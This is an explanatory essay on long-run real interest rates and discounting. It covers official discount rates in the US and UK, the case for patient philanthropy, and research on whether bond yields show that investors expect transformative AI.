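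This result depends little on the seven-century decline. Under Schmelzing's steepest trend, rates would have fallen by about half a point in those 29 years, compared with the 1.2 to 2.2 points in the table. Bauer and Rudebusch cite his 2020 paper only in a footnote, as evidence that the equilibrium rate changes. Their definition of that rate also assumes that it has no fixed trend over time, but Rogoff and colleagues later found one.

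They thought the forces behind low rates were unlikely to reverse in the foreseeable future, but real yields have since risen on both sides of the Atlantic. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*, written by market participants who advise the US government on its debt, describes a further move toward higher US rates since August 2026. If the equilibrium rate has risen too, the same method would now give a lower cost of carbon. A climate policy that followed the bond market this closely would need frequent revision, even if the damage from emissions had not changed.

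Longer records give steadier estimates. *Discounting the distant future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2023) used about a century of data on inflation, three-month bonds and ten-year bonds to estimate a long-term discount rate of 1.7% for the UK and 2.2% for the US. At those rates, the damage in 200 years would be worth $33,400 and $12,300 today, respectively. Stern's 1.4% is within one standard deviation of the UK estimate and two of the US estimate, so the market evidence can't clearly reject the rate he chose on ethical grounds. Farmer and colleagues also found that real rates were negative about a third of the time, so a floor at zero is wrong for individual years, although it may be sensible for averages over centuries.

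### Official rates in 2026

The United States has returned to higher discount rates. In 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a rate of 2% in Circular A-4, its guidance for analysing regulations. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked that version and reinstated the one from 2003, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7%, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. At 3%, the million dollars of damage in 200 years counts for about $2,500 today, and at 7% for less than a dollar. OMB also updates a separate set of rates every year along with the interest-rate assumptions in the federal budget, but these are not for regulatory analysis or benefit-cost analysis of public investment (OMB 2026).

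Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Its *Green Book*, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, has used an ethical approach since 2003. The old rate of 3.5% was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with σ at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. Under the schedule HM Treasury set out before the review, the rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

Freeman and Groom recalculated it in their June 2026 review. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised σ to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters:

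0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875%

They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and international guidelines, then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the country is already doing well. The government adopted the resulting 3% as the new headline rate in the October 2026 Budget. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

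For later years, Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years would then be worth about £78,000 today, compared with £51,000 on the old schedule. For projects that help most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, they recommended rates that start at 1.5% and fall to 0.75%, which would raise the value to £339,000. So the treatment of risk can affect the value more than the whole decline in the discount rate over time.

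Freeman and Groom's schedule falls by 0.75 points over a century, close to the low end of Schmelzing's range, but for a different reason. The old schedule rested on models of American interest rates, which they replaced with the British consumption data. Their rates fall because growth may be persistently slower. However, they want the Treasury to review its discount rate early if real market yields on government bonds stay negative for a sustained period, because such yields may be a sign of weak growth.

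### The case for giving later

A philanthropist who invests her money today can buy more help later, but the people she wants to help may need it less by then. The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting, which he calls patient philanthropy.

His argument starts from pure time preference, the ρ in the Ramsey rule (r = ρ + σg). Interest rates include ρ to compensate investors for their impatience. A philanthropist who cares equally about people whenever they live earns this compensation too, though she doesn't need it. If her beneficiaries' incomes grow at the same rate as everyone else's, the good her money can do grows by r − σg, or ρ, for each year she waits.

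*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that σ is 1, so that a pound does twice as much good for someone with half the income. A small gift's benefit is then proportional to its size divided by the recipient's income, so waiting helps if the fund grows faster than that income. The post puts the real return on global shares at 5.2% a year over the past 125 years, and income growth at the top of the world's poorest tenth at 2.62% a year over the past 35. At those rates, a gift invested for a century would do about 12 times as much good as one made now.

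The conclusion is sensitive to σ. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses a σ of 1.59, according to the discussion below the post. At that value, the fund must earn 1.59 × 2.62, or about 4.2% a year, to keep up with its recipients' falling need, and most of the advantage disappears.

The post doesn't use Schmelzing's data, and its rule and figures don't allow for falling returns. With σ at 1 and income growth of 2%, waiting a century to give multiplies the good a gift does by 20 if the return stays at 5%, but by only 9 if the return starts at 5% and falls by 1.6 basis points a year. In the second case, the best time to give would be after about 188 years, when the return had dropped to 2% and the gift would do about 17 times as much good as it would today. But if the return starts at 2%, roughly what safe bonds pay now, and falls at the same rate, waiting a century more than halves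 the good the gift does.

### Why the cause of the decline matters

These figures treat every fall in returns as a loss to the patient giver. Whether it is one depends on the cause.

If people have become more patient, as Stefanski and Trew argue, then ρ has fallen and a philanthropist gains less by waiting to give. If everyone cared about the future as much as she does, the return from investing would only make up for money doing less good as people grow richer, and she would gain nothing by waiting.

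A fall in rates matters less to patient givers if it reflects falling default risk. Suppose a medieval fund lends at 8% and has a 5% chance each year of losing the whole sum. Its average growth is 1.08 × 0.95 − 1, or 2.6%. A modern fund that lends at 2.6% with no risk grows just as fast on average, although the recorded rate has fallen by more than five points. To the extent that falling default risk explains the decline in Schmelzing's series, patient givers never had returns as high as the early recorded rates.

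Better markets leave philanthropists who wait to give worse off. A fund that will not spend for a century has little need to sell its assets quickly, so it could once earn extra interest, with little inconvenience, by holding loans that were hard to sell. As markets improved, that premium shrank and the fund lost income.

Foundations also don't have to hold bonds. Most own shares, and business returns seem to have fallen far less than lending rates, if at all. This is the best reply to anyone who uses his series against patient philanthropy. But part of the return on shares is compensation for risk, and shares tend to do badly in the same crises that make people poor. Freeman and Groom's argument for valuing pandemic preparation more highly also applies to a charitable fund, because money available in a disaster does more good than the same amount in a boom. Comparing average returns with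 average income growth ignores this and overstates the case for shares.

### Losing the fund, or missing the moment

A fund that waits a century to give also has to survive that long. *A Simple Case* suggests subtracting the yearly risk of loss from the return, so a 1% chance of losing everything turns 5.2% into 4.2%. With σ at 1.59, this eliminates the remaining advantage of waiting. In the example with a constant 5% return, the same risk cuts the gain over a century from 20-fold to about 7-fold. With falling returns, it cuts the gain from 9-fold to about 3-fold.

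A yearly risk of 1% doesn't seem excessive. Monasteries appear in Schmelzing's records as patient institutional lenders, and those in England lost their property when Henry VIII dissolved them between 1536 and 1540. Large funds with distant beneficiaries tempt governments that need money. The people who run a fund may also gradually abandon its founder's aims, which the post counts as another form of loss.

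Even when nobody takes the money, the law can prevent it from accumulating. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. If shares return 5.2%, a foundation that pays the minimum grows by about 0.2% a year, far more slowly than poor people's incomes. In England, charitable trusts can normally accumulate income for only 21 years. Some legal forms avoid these limits, and Founders Pledge runs a Patient Philanthropy Fund for donors who want to wait. But the longer donors wait, the more time there is for the rules to change.

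Waiting can also mean missing the best opportunities. One commenter on the post pointed out that if other donors fund the most effective charities within a few years, a later gift has to go to something less effective. The author replied that GiveWell recommended three charities in 2015, which it considered 5 to 10 times as effective as giving cash, and by 2018 recommended seven, at 5 to 15 times. Three years is too short to show whether the best opportunities are running out, and the list may have grown more because GiveWell's research improved than because the opportunities did.

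The calculation fits cash gifts to poor people best. For work to reduce the risk of human extinction, the author concedes that no simple model describes how costs change over time. If the present is an unusually important period for that work, a higher return on shares may not make up for the delay. Some people who expect transformative AI soon would rather borrow to give now.

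## Can bond yields tell us what investors expect of AI?

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates ought to be far higher than they are. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*. The title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which they most recently revised in June 2026.

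Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, with growth of 30% a year as the benchmark. In the Ramsey rule, expecting such growth raises g, and a risk of extinction raises ρ because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Both raise the real rate. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the rate from 3% to 31%.

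Actual rates were far lower. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues reasoned that either investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they are badly wrong. In the second case, a philanthropist who knows better should borrow while rates are low and spend the money on causes such as AI safety, and an investor could bet that real rates will rise.

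Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, because hopes of growth may raise them while fears of extinction lower them. Even without those fears, faster growth would raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, so news of it could lower share prices.

### What an uncertain transformation does to yields

The 31% figure applies only if everyone is sure of 30% growth. The table uses the same rule, with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, but assumes that growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% halfway through a bond's life.

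| Chance of the jump | 10-year real yield (%) | 30-year real yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 17.0 | 17.0 |

A 20% chance of a jump in growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield. If the jump happens, people will be about 120 times richer when the bond pays out, so an extra pound will hardly matter to them. Buyers therefore value the bond almost entirely for the case in which growth stays at 2%. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years has nearly the same effect on the yield, because the bond is worthless if nobody is alive to receive the payment.

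Low yields are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI within ten years, but weak evidence that they rule it out within thirty. Chow and colleagues drew the first conclusion. The subtitle of their post says that markets are not expecting such AI in the next 30 years. This is defensible if it means that investors think it less likely than not, but it doesn't follow that they put the chance near zero.

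Schmelzing's trend makes a small probability of transformation even harder to detect. It lowers real rates by 1.6 basis points a year, or about half a percentage point over 30 years. That is too small to hide a jump of 28 percentage points, but it would cancel the effect of a 14% chance of transformation on the 30-year yield.

### Why Chow and colleagues set the long record aside

In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues praise Schmelzing's archival work but give two reasons not to rely on series like his.

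Researchers have to infer expected inflation, usually from past inflation, which can mislead them even with modern data. In September 2023, American prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year. A simple statistical model would have projected that rate forward, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Chow and colleagues attribute this backward-looking method to Schmelzing, although his 2020 paper subtracted actual inflation from nominal rates.

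Their other reason is default risk. Schmelzing's real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that this was because lenders feared default rather than because they wanted more compensation for waiting. Chow and colleagues also think a falling default premium plausibly explains part of the long decline, alongside growing patience. This is the stronger objection, since errors about inflation should mostly cancel out over a century.

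Chow and colleagues prefer yields on inflation-linked bonds, which don't require them to guess future inflation. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. In these countries, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They concede that the data points are far from independent, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

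They also compared real rates with professional growth forecasts in a larger group of countries, after subtracting an estimate of default risk. When the ten-year growth forecast rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. Estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, and changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. If half a point is right, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 28. That would still be an enormous rise, but the effect of one extra point of growth on rates would be easy to miss.

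It is less clear whether growth expectations cause the higher rates. The 2023 version listed a test based on new patents as in progress. The December 2024 abstract, which Climateer Investing (2025) reposted, claims a causal effect. The evidence on extinction risk is thinner. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, which supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner. But nobody has measured how a risk to all of humanity affects interest rates.

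### The Industrial Revolution as a test

The last great acceleration in growth does not fit the argument well. In the data of Rogoff and colleagues, annual growth per person was about 0.9 percentage points higher in 1800–1914 than in 1500–1800. With σ at 1, the Ramsey rule predicts that real rates would rise by the same amount. Instead they fell by 2.2 points, about three points below the prediction.

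Falling default risk can account for some of that. Rates on the safer German mortgages fell by about 1.2 points over the two centuries between the midpoints of the periods. Government rates fell by about one point more, which shrinking default premiums could explain. But mortgage rates should have risen by 0.9 points instead of falling, so a gap of about two points remains.

Another possible reply is that nobody saw the growth coming. Real rates depend on expected growth, and a lender in 1800 had little reason to expect incomes to grow several times faster than before. This could explain why rates didn't rise at first, but not why they fell, or why lenders in the 1880s, who had grown up with industrial growth, still accepted low rates. The reply also weakens the case for using bond yields as a warning of transformative AI. If lenders could live through the Industrial Revolution without pricing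 it in, we can infer less from low yields today about whether another one is coming.

The difference in size helps Chow and colleagues more. A jump from 2% to 30% growth would be over thirty times as large as the acceleration after 1800. Whatever lowered rates by three points relative to the rule over two centuries could not offset a rise of 28 points, or even 15, in a few years. The nineteenth century is therefore weak evidence against their claim about explosive growth, but good evidence against inferring small changes in growth expectations from the level of real rates.

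### What happens to yields when a new model appears

Short-term movements in yields avoid some of these problems, because patience and default risk change little over a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

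Bond yields fell around AI model releases, on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders already had access to some of the models. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the fall.

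To test whether chance could produce this pattern, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. After correcting for testing many maturities, they found that movements this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 days. In a second test, they shifted the yields in time relative to the release dates and got 8% and 15% for the same two windows.

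The results are clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases by how forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median predicted date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. The fall in yields is concentrated in the first group, where the chance probabilities drop to 0.7% and 4% in the random-date test. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, although bad news should have raised them if good news lowered them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were mildly encouraging, because the forecast probability that AI would match humans by 2040 rose slightly around them too.

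Thirty dates is a small sample when bond yields also react to so much other news. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The results remain statistically significant when any one date is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are. The windows around the releases also overlap heavily. In 2025, a typical trading day fell within 30 days of about four releases, and the method for separating their effects assumes that every release moves yields in the same way.

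Daniel Björkegren compared bond yields around the releases of closed AI models, which their makers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. If AI progress itself moved yields, both kinds of release should have moved them in the same direction. One possible explanation is that investors care about who will collect the profits.

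### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the standard model, which treats the economy as one average consumer, falling yields mean slower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. With σ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of annual growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability.

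Neither total is believable. The first would eliminate most of America's normal growth during an investment boom. The second requires investors to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which alone would have added about 2.9 points to real yields, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. So either the effects of the releases can't be added together this way, or the standard model is incomplete.

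Inequality may affect interest rates, and models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, point in both directions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that the labour of future AI systems will be divided among households according to their wealth when the technology arrives. Households in the model therefore compete to be rich by that date, and they accept lower productive returns on capital in exchange for a claim on that labour. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before AI has transformed anything, compared with about 3% without the competition.

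In his 2026 model, by contrast, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may get none of those gains and may see their wages lose value, so they save more as the economy booms.

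Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in their original post, arguing that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence and would want to spend early. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. The disagreement is therefore about whose consumption sets the price of safe bonds. The original argument works if shareholders who gain from AI also trade bonds freely, but yields could fall as growth accelerates if bond prices depend on people who have little stake in AI.

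In Ricardo Caballero's version, interest rates can fall without anyone becoming poorer. AI enriches wealthy households, which save a large share of any gain, and their savings push rates down. This applies the inequality explanation for the centuries-long decline in rates to a period of a few years.

Growth might also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that tax revenue rises with the economy, while most American public spending depends on the number of pensioners or on votes in Congress. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points, even though riskless rates would rise. Congress could undo these effects by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

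Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation with credit default swaps, which insure investors against a government default. The price of insuring US debt for five years hardly changed around most model releases, which is evidence against a fall in the risk of outright default. But Kung and colleagues expect much of the effect to come through lower inflation and a smaller term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around model releases to declining term premiums. That fits Kung and colleagues' account, but it would also fit a greater demand for safe savings.

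If Kung and colleagues are right, industrial growth would help explain why government borrowing rates fell in the nineteenth century. It would have enlarged the tax base behind government debts and so lowered the rates on them, even if it raised the riskless rate. A larger tax base would not explain why German mortgage rates also fell.

The original argument can also fail if growth does not make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept one such exception, which they take from Philip Trammell. If AI keeps creating new things worth buying, such as treatments that no sum could buy before, people may want to save for the future however rich they expect to be. Riskless rates would then stay low despite very fast growth, although the risk of extinction would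 still raise them.

### Halperin's view in 2026

Halperin has become more cautious about numbers. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He maintains that investors do not seriously expect 30% growth in the coming years, but says that 5% growth, which would astound most economists, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

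More modest scenarios would be even harder to detect in bond yields. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. If σ is 1, that would raise real rates by less than half a point, which is about as much as they fall in 30 years on Schmelzing's trend.

AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to make them rich, because companies borrow to build data centres. Technology companies borrowed $250 billion worldwide between the start of 2026 and early June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). In May, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, and analysts gave this borrowing as one reason, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. Halperin thinks such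 borrowing is probably raising rates already. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that AI will raise real rates for a considerable period, although he grants that they usually fall as societies become richer and lending becomes safer.

These other influences make it risky to turn yields into probabilities. The 30-year real rate rose by 1.15 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. The simple calculation above would give the same rise if investors had raised their estimate of the chance of transformation within 30 years from zero to about 30%. Halperin attributes the rise in rates since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and we can't tell from the yield alone which explanation is right. When Benzell and Fradkin, in *Basil Halperin*, pressed him to convert interest rates into probabilities, he declined. He called the argument a sanity check on the shortest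 timelines and said his own forecasts depend much more on trends in what AI systems can do.

Anyone who accepted the second reading in 2023 and bet on rising real rates has probably made money, whether or not AI caused the rise. A rise of 1.15 percentage points lowers the price of a 30-year inflation-linked bond by about 29% if the bond makes its only payment at maturity.
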